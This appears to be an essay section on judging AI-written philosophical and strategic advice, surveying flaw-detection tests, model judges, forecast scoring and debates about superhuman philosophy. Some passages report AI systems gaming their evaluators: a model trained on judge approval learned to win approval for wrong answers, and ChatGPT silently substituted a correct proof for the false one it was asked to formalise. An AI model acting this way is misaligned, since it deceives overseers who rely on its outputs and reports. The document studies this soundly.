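Another test uses texts with flaws that the testers already know about. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) presents five datasets of long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, some sound and some flawed. For the science set, a model drafted wrong solutions, and specialists, most of them with doctorates, rewrote most of the drafts to make the errors subtler, aiming to fool even non-experts who had time to search the internet. Each flawed solution also had to have a clear first error, so that other experts would agree on where it went wrong.

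A judge can then be right in two ways, by saying that a solution is flawed and by naming the flaw. Naming the flaw is often much harder, and it matters because someone who rejects a bad argument for the wrong reason may accept the next one. In the medical set, where the flaws were a model's own mistakes, a clinician working alone accepted 92% of the sound answers but caught only 44% of the flawed ones. The clinician's explanation of the error matched the reference explanation in 34% of the cases scored.

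Flaws in an argument are also harder to identify when its conclusion is right. Experienced programmers' accounts of the error matched 60% of the time when the conclusion was wrong, but only 26% of the time when the conclusion was right and the reasoning was bad. The officer should expect the same difficulty if the foundation ought to change its spending but the report gives poor reasons for doing so.

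A test needs sound texts as well as flawed ones, because a judge who rejects everything will catch every error. Suppose a foundation receives 100 reports, 30 of which have a serious flaw, and its judges flag 70% of the flawed reports and 20% of the sound ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 21 | 9 | 30 |
| Sound | 14 | 56 | 70 |
| Total | 35 | 65 | 100 |

Of the 35 flagged reports, 21 (60%) are seriously flawed, as are 9 (14%) of the 65 that pass. So a flag is a reason to look at a report again, not to reject it outright, and a pass doesn't rule out a serious flaw.

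Suppose 30 of 100 reports are flawed, and an AI critic raises the share of flawed reports that judges catch to 90% but also leads them to flag half of the sound ones. They then flag 62 reports, of which only 27 (44%) are flawed. Of the 38 that pass, just 3 (8%) are flawed. The critic is worth using if a bad grant costs much more than an unnecessary review, but not if each flag means paying a philosopher for a day.

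The results also depend on how many reports are flawed. If only 10 in 100 were flawed, the original judges would flag 7 of those and 18 sound ones, so 72% of their flags would be false alarms. Judges may also become more suspicious if they know a test contains many errors. In the medical study, one clinician agreed with the model less often after learning how badly it did on those questions, although the others didn't change.

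The rated critiques in the previous section already provide something similar for philosophy. The objection that Aunt Dahlia's first premise contains an "ought" is known to be mistaken, so one can count how many judges accept it. The officer could make a test closer to her own needs by asking a philosopher to prepare several pairs of short reports, with one report in each pair soundly reasoned and the other containing a fault. The philosopher might change the meaning of a word halfway through, delete a needed premise, misstate a theorem or remove the reply to a strong objection. A second philosopher, who doesn't know what the first changed, should confirm that the fault is there and that the other version has no equally serious one.

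Her judges would then read one version from each pair, some with AI help and some without, and write down what they think is wrong. She should score the false alarm rate separately from the rate of errors caught, and count a fault as found only if the judge describes it correctly. The test can't include disputed premises, because philosophers wouldn't agree on whether they were faults. It also needs more than a few texts, because if judges catch 7 of 10 planted errors, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%.

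### Letting a model be the judge

The 2026 evidence doesn't support leaving the judging to a model as well for work of this kind, at least without further training, although it would be much cheaper. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated AI-written hypotheses based on their own recent papers. Three AI systems from 2025 then rated hypotheses on the same scales for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and none of their ratings had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists'.

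The models scored almost everything in the upper middle of the scale, and encouraging them to use extreme scores barely helped. With a model judge like this, the officer would see nearly every report rated fairly good.

A small model that Bao and colleagues trained on the scientists' ratings did better. Given two biology hypotheses, it correctly predicted which one a scientist would rate higher in 69% of cases for novelty, 62% for feasibility and 67% for probability. For comparison, human reviewers of conference papers agree 61% of the time about which of two papers is better. But the scientists preferred ideas that resembled their own, so a model trained to match their ratings may learn that preference along with their expertise. Newer models may well agree more closely with experts, as they do on critiques that experts have rated.

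Using several model judges helps less than using several people if the models make the same mistakes. Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building*, asked 73 social scientists and 25 models to predict which features of academic papers are associated with discussion of racial or gender inequality. In the simpler task on race, individual people and models were about equally accurate, scoring 0.41 and 0.42 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Combining predictions raised the score to 0.58 for people but only to 0.48 for models, because the people's errors differed more and so more of them cancelled out.

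The same experiment should make human judges cautious too. Raters who didn't know whether a theory came from a model or a person thought the models' theories were better. Those theories were more elaborate, but the extra complexity was not associated with more accurate predictions.

Model judges can also make one another less accurate. Carro and colleagues had panels of models discuss debates they had read. When every judge was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority abandoned correct answers more often than they corrected wrong ones. Panels of seven that mixed models improved from 58% to 64% through discussion, while panels of seven copies of the same model fell from 51% to 48%. The mixed panels also had more varied instructions, so the mix of models may not explain the whole difference.

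A judge that works well at first can become less reliable if a writer keeps adapting to it. Kenton and colleagues trained a model on mathematics using a judge's approval as the reward. Without a critic, the model learned to win approval for wrong answers, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer and raised the model's best accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for a model trained with the answer key.

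The officer could cause the same problem without training anything. Suppose a model judge wrongly approves 10% of unsound arguments, and she asks the first system to keep rewriting an unsound report until the judge approves it. If each draft has an independent 10% chance of approval, there is an 88% chance that at least one of the first 20 will pass. An approval after many rejections looks the same as an approval of the first draft, so she should record how many drafts the judge has rejected.

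Someone also has to check the AI judge. Even *FindTheFlaws* relies partly on a Claude model to decide whether two descriptions refer to the same error, and some of the models it grades are also Claude models. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that this may favour certain styles of explanation. If the officer asks a third model whether the second judged the first correctly, she then has to check the third, and all three may miss the same errors.

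People have to check some of the verdicts themselves. Suppose a model judge approves 50 short arguments and the officer pays a philosopher to examine 20 of them, chosen at random, without telling him the verdicts. If he finds serious flaws in six, she should expect about 15 of the 50 to be flawed and stop relying on the model's approval in place of his. If he finds none, up to about 14% of the approved arguments could still be flawed. She should also have him examine some of the rejected arguments, which may include good but unusual ones.

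## Judging strategic advice whose results cannot be compared

The strategic half of the officer's report is a plan to move money from the clinics into pandemic early warning and AI safety research. She would learn much less than one might expect from testing the plan by following it, even though a plan, unlike the claim that future people matter, has results.

### Why waiting teaches so little

If the foundation closes clinics to pay for an early-warning system, nobody will see how the same districts would have fared with the clinics open. If health officials later contain a new virus, they might have contained it without the early-warning system. The officer can test part of the plan by choosing ten of twenty districts by lot to receive the system first, then comparing how quickly the two groups notice ordinary outbreaks such as measles. She can't test the plan's effect on the risk of extinction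 this way, because there is only one human species to observe.

The events that matter most are also rare. Suppose the chance of a severe pandemic is 2% a year, and the plan halves that chance if it works. The chance of ten years without a severe pandemic is then about 90% if the plan works and 82% if it doesn't. That is a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1, so ten years without a severe pandemic would raise her confidence that the plan works from 50% to about 53%. The foundation would have replaced the AI system that gave the advice long before then.

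Good decisions can also turn out badly. Suppose good plans succeed 70% of the time and mediocre ones 50%, and the officer starts out 50% confident that a plan is good. One failure should lower her confidence to 38%, and one success should raise it to 58%. A board that fires an adviser after one bad year, or keeps one after a good year, is mostly responding to luck. So the officer has to judge the plan mainly by what she can find out before she acts on it.

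### Taking the plan apart

Strategic advice often combines several kinds of claim in one sentence. Suppose the AI system writes that the foundation should close half its clinics and pay for an early-warning system that will halve detection times by 2031, because future lives count as much as present ones and twelve of the twenty districts have no laboratory that can identify a new virus. The officer can split this into four parts.

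| Part | In the plan | How to judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Value premise | Future lives count as much as present ones | Weigh the arguments, after which the board has to take a position |
| Factual claim | Twelve districts have no suitable laboratory | Check records and call the districts |
| Forecast | The system will halve detection times by 2031 | Look at the forecaster's past accuracy, and later at the outcome |
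| Recommendation | Close half the clinics and pay for the system | Ask whether it follows from the other parts and whether another use of the money would do better |

An epidemiologist can correct the claim about laboratories and a philosopher can correct the value premise, but neither has special authority on the other's question. Splitting the advice also helps when trustees disagree. If two of them want to keep the clinics, one may doubt the forecast while the other rejects the value premise, and better data could change only the first trustee's mind.

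The officer can then work out how large an effect the grants need for the recommendation to be right. In the earlier example, the report assumed 100 trillion future people, and the clinics would save 2,000 lives with the same money. The grants would save more lives in expectation if they cut the risk of extinction by more than 2,000 divided by 100 trillion, or one in 50 billion, but no one can say whether they would.

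But suppose she counts only people alive today, and a severe pandemic would kill ten million of them. Early warning then saves more lives on average than the clinics if it cuts the chance of such a pandemic by more than one in 5,000. That reduction is still hard to estimate, but epidemiologists can at least reason from past outbreaks. Some of the plan may therefore deserve funding whatever the board thinks about the far future, and she can repeat the calculation for each grant.

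### Scoring the forecasts

The usual measure of a forecast is the *Brier score*, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier:

*Brier score = (stated probability − outcome)²*

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible one scores 1, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose the AI system gives an 80% chance that the health ministry signs an agreement by June, a 30% chance that the first laboratory opens late, and a 10% chance that the project overruns its budget. The ministry signs, the laboratory opens late and the project stays within budget. The gaps between forecast and outcome are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, their squares are 0.04, 0.49 and 0.01, and the average score is 0.18.

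Because the errors are squared, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. A forecaster who thinks an event has a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.21 if she says so, and a worse score of 0.25 if she says 90% to sound decisive. But scores are comparable only on the same questions. If one project in ten overruns its budget, someone who says "10%" every time will average 0.09 without knowing anything about the individual projects. The officer should therefore compare the system with a simple rule like that one, not with 0.25.

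Even an excellent score doesn't show that the recommendation was right, because she can score forecasts only for the course the foundation takes. Suppose the system predicts that health officials will notice 60% of outbreaks within 30 days if the foundation pays for early warning, and 20% if it doesn't. The true figures are 60% and 55%. The foundation pays, the 60% forecast proves accurate, and the 20% forecast can't be scored. The system's record looks excellent, though it overstated the benefit of the grant eightfold. If she had randomly chosen which districts got early warning, results from the other districts would have revealed the mistake.

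The Brier score is also useless for comparing very small probabilities. If one forecaster gives extinction a chance of one in a billion and another gives it one in a trillion, both will score practically 0 unless extinction happens. Combining several forecasters' predictions with the weighted-majority algorithm doesn't help, since the algorithm also needs outcomes to learn from.

### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

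When people can't judge a recommendation by its results, they usually ask someone experienced. *TASTE*, the test of AI safety proposals by Baig and colleagues, measures how well models can predict that kind of opinion. Its judges had a task much like the officer's because they had to choose between untried plans, many of which concerned risks from future systems.

The team started with 93 proposals that researchers had written for a fellowship at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have prompted them, such as why defences against malicious instructions pass their tests and then fail against new attacks. The team added some questions of its own and settled on 45. It then had the model write and filter many new proposals, and kept 135, three for each question.

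Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety judged the proposals, with four researchers assigned to each question. They gave each proposal an overall score from 1 (about what a typical language model would write) to 5 (about what a full-time safety researcher would write), and rated their own confidence as weak, medium or strong. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

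The researchers' first scores barely predicted one another's. When one researcher preferred one of two proposals, researchers from the other discussion pair agreed 53% of the time, and chance would give 50%. Discussion didn't improve overall agreement, which was 49% afterwards. But when a researcher was strongly confident after discussion, the others agreed 68% of the time, compared with 59% for strongly confident judgments made before it. So discussion seems to have helped mainly the researchers who ended up confident, and a panel that records only scores would miss this.

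Baig and colleagues also recorded the discussions and sorted the causes of disagreement. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work, both of which a conversation can fix. Different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations, accounted for 23%. Another 21% came from giving different weights to importance, novelty and ease of execution. The officer's method of splitting the advice would have separated these last two kinds of disagreement, which are about forecasts and values.

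To build the test, the team kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher was strongly confident about both after discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. One proposal appeared in 40 of the 166 pairs that qualified, so the team limited each proposal to ten pairs. That left 92 pairs made from 50 proposals. The correct answer for each pair is whichever proposal that one researcher preferred.

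The 77% estimate for human experts comes from researchers who had rated the same proposals but hadn't discussed them with the researcher who set the answer. For each proposal, the team picked one of their scores at random, then checked which proposal in the pair scored higher. Baig and colleagues' summary of the work gives a higher agreement rate, 83%, for the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals. These pairs are the clearest cases in the collection, so experts choosing between two decent plans would probably agree less.

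### How much 60% means

The 19 models scored between about 41% and 60%, with Claude Fable 5 at the top. A score of 60% on 92 pairs has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 92), or about five percentage points. Doubling that gives a margin of about ten points, so Fable's true accuracy could be anywhere from 50% to 70%. The real margin is wider because the pairs share proposals, and a model that misjudges one proposal can get several pairs wrong.

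Fable also had the best score of the 19 models. If all 19 had only guessed, there would be about an even chance that at least one of them got 55 or more of the 92 pairs right (60%). One reason to think that Fable did more than guess is that its score rose from 48% when it reasoned briefly to 60% when it reasoned as long as it could. It improved by the same amount in a harder version of the test, in which it scored one proposal at a time.

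Critics have objected that neither the researchers nor the models had a fair chance. The researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and an hour to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal. The models wrote a few thousand words at most and couldn't search the web. The researchers could also talk to one another, and their agreement was no better than chance until they did. On this view, the study shows only that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed the proposals.

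The team accepts that this wording is more precise, but replies that a good reasoning model should benefit more from extra thinking time than from a staged discussion. That is plausible for Fable, but no other model improved with effort in both versions of the test, so more time might not have helped the others. The team also doesn't address how time affects the human judgments. If the researchers had spent a day on each proposal, they might have preferred different ones, which would change the answer key.

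Newer models don't seem to be closing the gap. *AI #195*, a November 2026 issue of Zvi's weekly newsletter, reports that once a shortcut is removed, scores have been falling over time, especially for OpenAI's models, to below chance. Zvi suggests that the models may have a different philosophy of research from the people who set the answers.

A score well below chance would support him. A model that reliably gets 40% must be responding to something in the proposals that these researchers dislike or don't care about, since anyone could reverse its choices and be right 60% of the time. But on 92 pairs, a model that guesses at random will score 40% or less about once in 30 tries, so a single low score is weak evidence.

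A clearer example comes from the original results, where Fable got 69% right on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. In the other 18 pairs, both proposals answered the same question. If the 69% and the overall 60% come from the same set-up, Fable got only about 4 of those 18 right. Models tended to prefer the proposal that answered the question more directly, though under the rubric neither people nor models were supposed to focus on that. When the team hid the question, the models' accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 points.

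The officer can copy this by leaving out her original request when she asks a model to choose between two plans. She should also ask twice, reversing the order of the plans the second time, because order alone changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points.

### Learning from what journals accept

In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) used journals' publication records, a much larger source of professional opinion than ten researchers. They took 120 recent management articles, 30 from each of four tiers of journal, and cut each down to a pitch containing the research question and the theory but no methods, results or names. People and models then tried to identify each article's tier from its pitch.

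| Judge | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% |
| Eleven leading AI models, average | 31.1% |
| 174 junior researchers, working alone | 31.7% |
| 48 editors and editorial board members, working alone | 36.2% |
| Best of the eleven models | 38.8% |
| Junior researchers, majority vote | 40.8% |
| Editors and board members, majority vote | 41.6% |
| Four models trained on past publications | 55.0–59.2% |

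The majority votes exclude ties, which removed 31 of the 120 pitches from the editors' results. Only about three editors rated each pitch. Editors' seniority, familiarity with the topic and confidence all failed to predict which of them would be right, which is a reason not to rely on the confidence filter that worked in *TASTE*.

The leading models rated the pitches too generously. Six of the eleven never put a pitch in the bottom tier, and Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the pitches in one tier. The models did much better at comparing pitches. When shown two from different tiers, three of the leading models picked the one from the better journal 74–79% of the time. They apparently had a fair sense of which idea was stronger but little sense of where the boundaries between tiers lay. Similarly, the editors agreed moderately on the order of the pitches but hardly at all on the tiers. To get a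 useful answer from either models or editors, an officer should ask which plan is better rather than whether a plan is good.

The trained models learned from 4,479 earlier pitches labelled with their journals' tiers. Gong and colleagues conclude that a profession's publication record preserves collective judgment that its members can't put into words. The models may have relied on superficial clues, though. Gong and colleagues argue that they can't have, since the same models scored near chance before training, but the training could have taught them which phrases or topics go with which journals. The smaller of two trained models, at least, seems to have depended heavily on wording, since its accuracy fell from 57.5% to 33.3% when the researchers shortened the pitches. The larger model's accuracy fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%.

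Judging the editors by journal tier also puts them at a disadvantage, because where an article appears depends partly on its data and methods, which the pitch left out. An editor may be right that an idea is excellent and still get the tier wrong because the researchers tested it badly and had to publish in a weaker journal.

Journal standards also change over time. A model trained on articles published between 2015 and 2020 scored 46.7% on the new ones, compared with 58.3% for the same model trained on recent articles, and it rated about 50% too many pitches as exceptional. The researchers attribute this to increased competition for the top journals. If they are right, the same idea would now land in a lower tier without being any worse. They describe journal tier as a stand-in for the field's opinion, not a measure of merit, and warn that their models may inherit a bias toward safe work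 within dominant schools of thought.

The officer's foundation also has a record of this kind. A model trained on the foundation's past decisions would predict the board's decisions very well, and would reject the report because the board has always paid for clinics.

### Agreement or quality

Ranking models by how often they agree with experts can put the least accurate model first. If experts pick the better of two plans 70% of the time, a model that picks it 80% of the time, with independent errors, will agree with them on 62% of pairs (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3). A flawless model will agree with them on 70%. A model that has learned the experts' tastes can agree with them on every pair, but it will be right only 70% of the time.

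Agreement among the experts is ambiguous in the same way. If the *TASTE* researchers made independent errors, agreement of 77% would mean that each was right about 87% of the time. If they agree because they trained in the same few places and like the same techniques, they could be right much less often. Some models in the study seem to have learned such preferences. When the team showed them examples of earlier ratings, the models' explanations often relied on which techniques particular researchers liked.

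In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the literature of four computing fields up to the end of 2025, had them write more than 90,000 research proposals, and measured how well these matched the papers published in those fields in 2026. For comparison, they measured how well the 2026 papers matched one another. The proposals reached about 26% of that level for the works they cited and 18% for their ideas. The models often picked the same problems as human researchers but seldom the same approach. Zhong and colleagues point out a limit of their own test, which is that a proposal that matches no paper may still be a good direction that nobody has taken yet.

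As a check, experts reviewed AI proposals and human papers without knowing which were which. The proposals that matched no human paper were rated lowest, which suggests that most were weak ideas rather than missed opportunities. This is useful evidence because the reviewers could have liked an idea that nobody had published. But the AI proposals fell furthest behind on expected success, which the reviewers had to predict, and their predictions may reflect the field's habits. The experts didn't carry out the proposals, so nobody knows how many of the low-rated ones would have worked.

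Judging strategy is very different when its results can be measured. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) set eight open-ended problems in AI research on which researchers can measure how well an approach works, so the outcome didn't depend on whether anyone liked the model's strategy. The model chose the experiments and interpreted them, while a fixed coding agent ran them. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing about 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt by a human expert, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37.

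*TasteVal* supplies the problem, while *TASTE* and *IdeaTaste* largely test which problem or approach is worth pursuing. So we can't conclude from the three tests that models have good judgment and that *TASTE* and *IdeaTaste* only measure whether models share human preferences. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found a similar split in political science. The newest models designed better studies than those a leading scholar had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. Models may be worse at choosing what to work on. People may also find it harder to recognise a good choice, and agreement scores can't separate these explanations.

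Running both proposals in some of the *TASTE* pairs would help. The human proposals that the test drew on were four-month projects for one or two people, with up to $15,000 of computing a month. Running both proposals in 20 pairs at that scale would cost up to $2.4 million in computing, plus salaries. Someone would still have to judge which results were more valuable, but they would have findings to judge instead of predictions.

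The officer can't afford that, but she can again pick judges with different biases, such as a rural doctor, a virologist and an economist who dislikes the far-future argument. She should ask each judge who disagrees which line of the plan he rejects. A judge who doubts that detection times will halve is disputing a forecast, which she can test, while one who says "this isn't what we're for" is disputing a value premise, which is for the board to decide.

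She can also ask for the plan in stages. The foundation could start with the grants that make sense even when judged only by their benefits to people alive today, make them in randomly chosen districts, and write down beforehand what results would make it stop. It should keep the clinics open during this stage if it can, because grants are easy to delay, but a closed clinic is hard to reopen once its nurses have found other jobs.

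## When the work is better than any available judge

So far, somebody has always known enough to help the officer. Suppose she asks her question again in a few years, and a newer system replies that both sides of the dispute about people who never exist share a confusion. It introduces a new concept, uses it to rebuild the ethics of changing populations, and again recommends spending most of the budget on the far future. Her five philosophers, who may also be novices compared with this system, study the answer for a month. Three think it is wrong, one thinks it may be brilliant, and one can't work out what it means.

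This puzzle appears in Plato's *Charmides* (trans. W.R.M. Lamb, 1927), where Socrates asks how anyone could tell a real doctor from a pretender. Knowledge of health and disease makes someone a doctor. To test him, you would have to find out whether what he says about them is true and what he does about them is right, and only a doctor could do that. A person who understood knowledge in general, but not medicine, could not test him, because he could recognise experts only in his own craft.

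Socrates admits that a general skill of recognizing knowledge would be wonderful. Everyone would do what they understood and leave the rest to people who knew better, so households and states would run without error. The officer would like to run her foundation that way.

Socrates argues in Plato's *Charmides* that only a doctor can tell a real doctor from an impostor. Patients can answer him by seeing whether they recover. But philosophy may be what Nguyen calls a cognitive island, a subject in which people need expertise to recognize experts. If so, Socrates' argument applies to it almost unchanged.

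### Recognising good work and producing it

The argument's weak point is its assumption that a judge needs the same skill as the person she judges. People often recognise good work they could never have produced. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog gives the example of the British moral philosopher Derek Parfit. Seeing that Parfit's philosophy is very good is much easier than writing philosophy at his level.

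Good work beyond a reader's expertise is easiest to recognize when it gives her something small to check by a standard she already accepts. Many philosophers once defined knowledge as justified true belief. But if you look at a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago, you may believe with good reason that it's three o'clock, and be right, and still not know it. Edmund Gettier made cases of this kind famous in 1963 with a three-page paper. Most people can see the problem within a minute, though few of the philosophers who accepted the definition had thought of it.

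Some superhuman philosophy would be like this. Weinberg (2026), in *Those OpenAI Math Results*, points out that philosophers can in principle settle whether an argument is valid, what a belief implies and whether a principle is compatible with a judgment. He expects AI to become good at such questions, including versions with too many variables for a person to track. If the new system found that three of the officer's moral beliefs contradict one another, a logician could confirm the contradiction no matter how hard it had been to find. The officer would then know that she had to give up one of the three beliefs, but she would not know which one.

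Good work is hardest to recognize when it challenges the standard the judge is using. Carlsmith describes how philosophers typically revise their general principles and their intuitions about cases in light of each other until they fit, a state called *reflective equilibrium*. A judge who rates theories by how well they fit her present intuitions will mark down a theory that shows those intuitions are mistaken. She can't fix this by ignoring her intuitions, because then she would have little left to judge with.

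Bentham's Bulldog suggests making use of people's ability to recognize better reasoning than they can produce. Human philosophers would grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, regardless of whether the graders agree with the conclusions, and developers would use the grades to train systems somewhat better than the graders. Those systems would grade the next generation, and so on up an "escalating ladder". He accepts that this could fail if greater skill stops leading to agreement, so that the ideal Kantian and the ideal utilitarian are equally good philosophers.

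Small errors in the grading could also build up. If each generation of graders kept 90% of what made the previous standard a good one, only 35% would remain after ten generations, and the systems at the top would be extremely good at meeting a different standard. Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed him for the research group Forethought, doubts that this kind of repeated self-evaluation works well enough.

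### What a rejection means

If a panel understands a report and rejects it, the report is probably bad. But if the panel rejects a report that is beyond the judges' expertise, the report may be wrong, or they may not understand it yet.

Suppose a panel rejects 90% of bad reports, 20% of the good reports it can follow, and 80% of the good reports it can't. The officer starts out 50% confident that a report is good.

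| Panel's verdict | Her confidence if the panel can follow good work of this kind | Her confidence if it can't |
|---|---|---|
| Approves | 89% | 67% |
| Rejects | 18% | 47% |

In the second column, she learns almost nothing from a rejection. An approval still helps, but only if the panel seldom approves bad reports. If a persuasive writer gets the panel to approve 20% of bad reports instead of 10%, the panel approves good and bad reports equally often, and she learns nothing from either verdict.

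Experts have dismissed good work before. In 1879 the German logician Gottlob Frege published *Begriffsschrift*, a short book with a new notation for logic. Ernst Schröder and John Venn, two of the leading logicians of the time, reviewed it unfavourably and preferred George Boole's existing system. Philosophers now regard the book as the beginning of modern logic, because it gave a general way to handle sentences that combine "every" and "some", such as "everyone loves someone". The reviewers were partly right, since Frege's notation was awkward and nobody uses it today, but they judged his ideas by it.

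David Hume wrote that his *Treatise of Human Nature*, now one of the most studied books in philosophy, "fell dead-born from the press" when it came out in 1739. He later blamed its failure more on how he had written it than on what it said.

These stories are easy to find because the books survived. If experts dismissed 1,000 ambitious works, ten of which were good, and later readers rescued five of those, historians of philosophy would write about the five, and hardly anyone would write about the 990 that deserved to be forgotten. Someone who read only the histories might conclude that dismissal is a mark of genius, even though 99% of the dismissals were correct. She would also never hear of the five good works that nobody rescued.

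Mathematicians can settle such disagreements more easily. Marcus, in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*, quotes an account of how an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős. Most people who had worked on the conjecture believed it was true and tried to prove it. According to the mathematician Thomas Bloom, the model often gets its most surprising results by pursuing approaches that people might dismiss as a waste of time. The counterexample settled the question regardless of what experts had believed. A philosopher who persists with an unpopular idea rarely produces anything as decisive.

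Judges may also reject work because it falls outside their own tradition. A commenter on Wei Dai's post *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* notes that analytic philosophers, who prize explicit argument, and phenomenologists, who start from the structure of experience, may each say that the other's work isn't philosophy. Each side would hope for a superhuman philosopher from its own tradition and might not recognise one from another.

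The officer should again ask each judge which step is false. Other people can check an objection like "The definition on page 12 contradicts the one on page 30." "I can't see why anyone would believe this" may be a good reason to reject a student's essay, but it is much weaker evidence against work that is beyond the judge. She can also ask the judges who reject the report to summarise its main argument first, and ask the one who admires it whether their summaries are fair. If the summaries are unfair, she should give the rejections little weight.

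### Proofs that experts could check before they could read them

Mathematicians faced work beyond their own ability on October 6, 2026, when OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of results. The model had tried about 4,000 problems and used an average of about three hours of computing per result it found. Weinberg reports that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz called the papers "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help", but said there was a lot to learn from them. One result was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which she had worked towards for many years.

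These specialists were in some ways in the officer's position, but they could check the work by other means. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), about 42% of the main results came with a formal version in Lean, so a computer could verify them before anyone understood them. Mathematicians could check the rest for mistakes by a shared standard. Within a day, OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Zvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, notes that the three withdrawn manuscripts came from a group without Lean proofs.

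Even in mathematics, though, this check covers less than it seems to. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show that when an AI system translates a written proof into Lean, the computer may approve a different proof. In one test, they gave ChatGPT a true statement, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, along with a false proof, and asked for that proof in Lean. The false proof factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is wrong because at *x* = 0 the original expression equals 1 and the factored one equals −1. ChatGPT quietly used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and produced a valid proof. Someone who saw only that the Lean version had passed might have gone on believing the false proof.

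Bastounis and colleagues found mismatches of this kind in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. At one point the paper states a stronger bound than the corresponding Lean code proves, and at another the code proves a different bound by a different argument. They don't say the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

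So mathematicians can be sure of the theorem without being sure of the explanation that came with it, and for many purposes the theorem is enough. The officer would have only the explanation, and she would be relying on it to give the real reason for the conclusion. A simplified version of the new system's argument could be wrong even if the full argument is sound, or convincing even if the full argument is unsound.

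### Could anyone confirm that an AI is good at philosophy?

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, has argued for years that people don't understand philosophical competence well enough to know when an AI system has it. In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, he compares philosophy with drawing hands, which image generators used to get wrong by adding a sixth finger or a second thumb.

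The two problems have some similar causes. Hands took up a small part of most training pictures, and good philosophy is a small part of the text that models learn from, mixed with plenty of bad philosophy. But developers could photograph more hands, they understood how hands work, and anyone could see at a glance whether a picture was wrong. Wei Dai thinks developers have none of these advantages with philosophy.

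He therefore worries most about systems that seem to improve. As long as AI philosophy is obviously bad, almost nobody relies on it. If it came to look good without being good, many more people would rely on it, and it would be hard to persuade them to stop.

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, is more hopeful. He splits the problem into capability and disposition. He expects the capability to arrive eventually, because a system far more intelligent than people would know how they reason about ethics, much as it would know how they play chess. Getting the system to reason that way is harder. He thinks this is mostly a version of a problem researchers face anyway, which is how to get honest, careful work out of AI on questions that are hard to check, such as whether a new AI system is safe to release.

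He wants AI systems to do what he calls "human-like philosophy", the sort that people would endorse on reflection, which is also a more modest aim than finding the final truth. Researchers could work towards this by training models on excellent human examples, having the best philosophers grade work they couldn't have written, studying how models extend ideas to unfamiliar cases, and looking inside the models for signs of how they reached their conclusions. They could use AI to help with all of these.

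In a reply below the essay, Wei Dai says that these methods don't remove the difficulty. Human examples and grades are slow and expensive to produce, and they can't be checked against anything trustworthy. Human graders may also be unsafe judges of a system that can win approval they should withhold. Methods such as debate have been underwhelming so far, and philosophy may be harder for them than other subjects. Philosophers also disagree so much that a good deal of human philosophy must be wrong, and a system that copied it faithfully would copy the mistakes.

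Carlsmith grants that ethics may be harder to evaluate than other subjects because results provide no feedback. His best reply is that people don't need to solve philosophy, or even know how they would solve it, before taking the next step. He argues that people have always acted without knowing where their actions would eventually lead, and that most philosophical mistakes are survivable. He thinks a mistake is catastrophic mainly when it sends people permanently in the wrong direction.

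Wei Dai would answer that the permanent step could come before anyone notices the mistake. If AI systems become better than people at almost everything except philosophy, he thinks it may be too late to stop and close the gap. He sees one narrow way out, which is for the systems to realise that they are bad at philosophy and understand why that matters, but he expects them to lack this insight too.

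The two positions are closer than they sound. Wei Dai is right that nobody can currently confirm that a system is a better philosopher than the best people, and none of the methods Carlsmith lists would do so. But people can use a system's answers without that confirmation, as long as they can correct wrong ones later. So the disagreement matters most for decisions that people can't reverse.

### Whether philosophy has truths of its own

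Carlsmith calls his goal "human-like" and not "correct" philosophy because he leaves open whether philosophical truths are independent of what people think. *Moral realists* hold that moral questions have answers that are independent in this way. *Anti-realists* disagree, and many of them think that the right answer for people depends in some way on what those people would accept after enough reflection.

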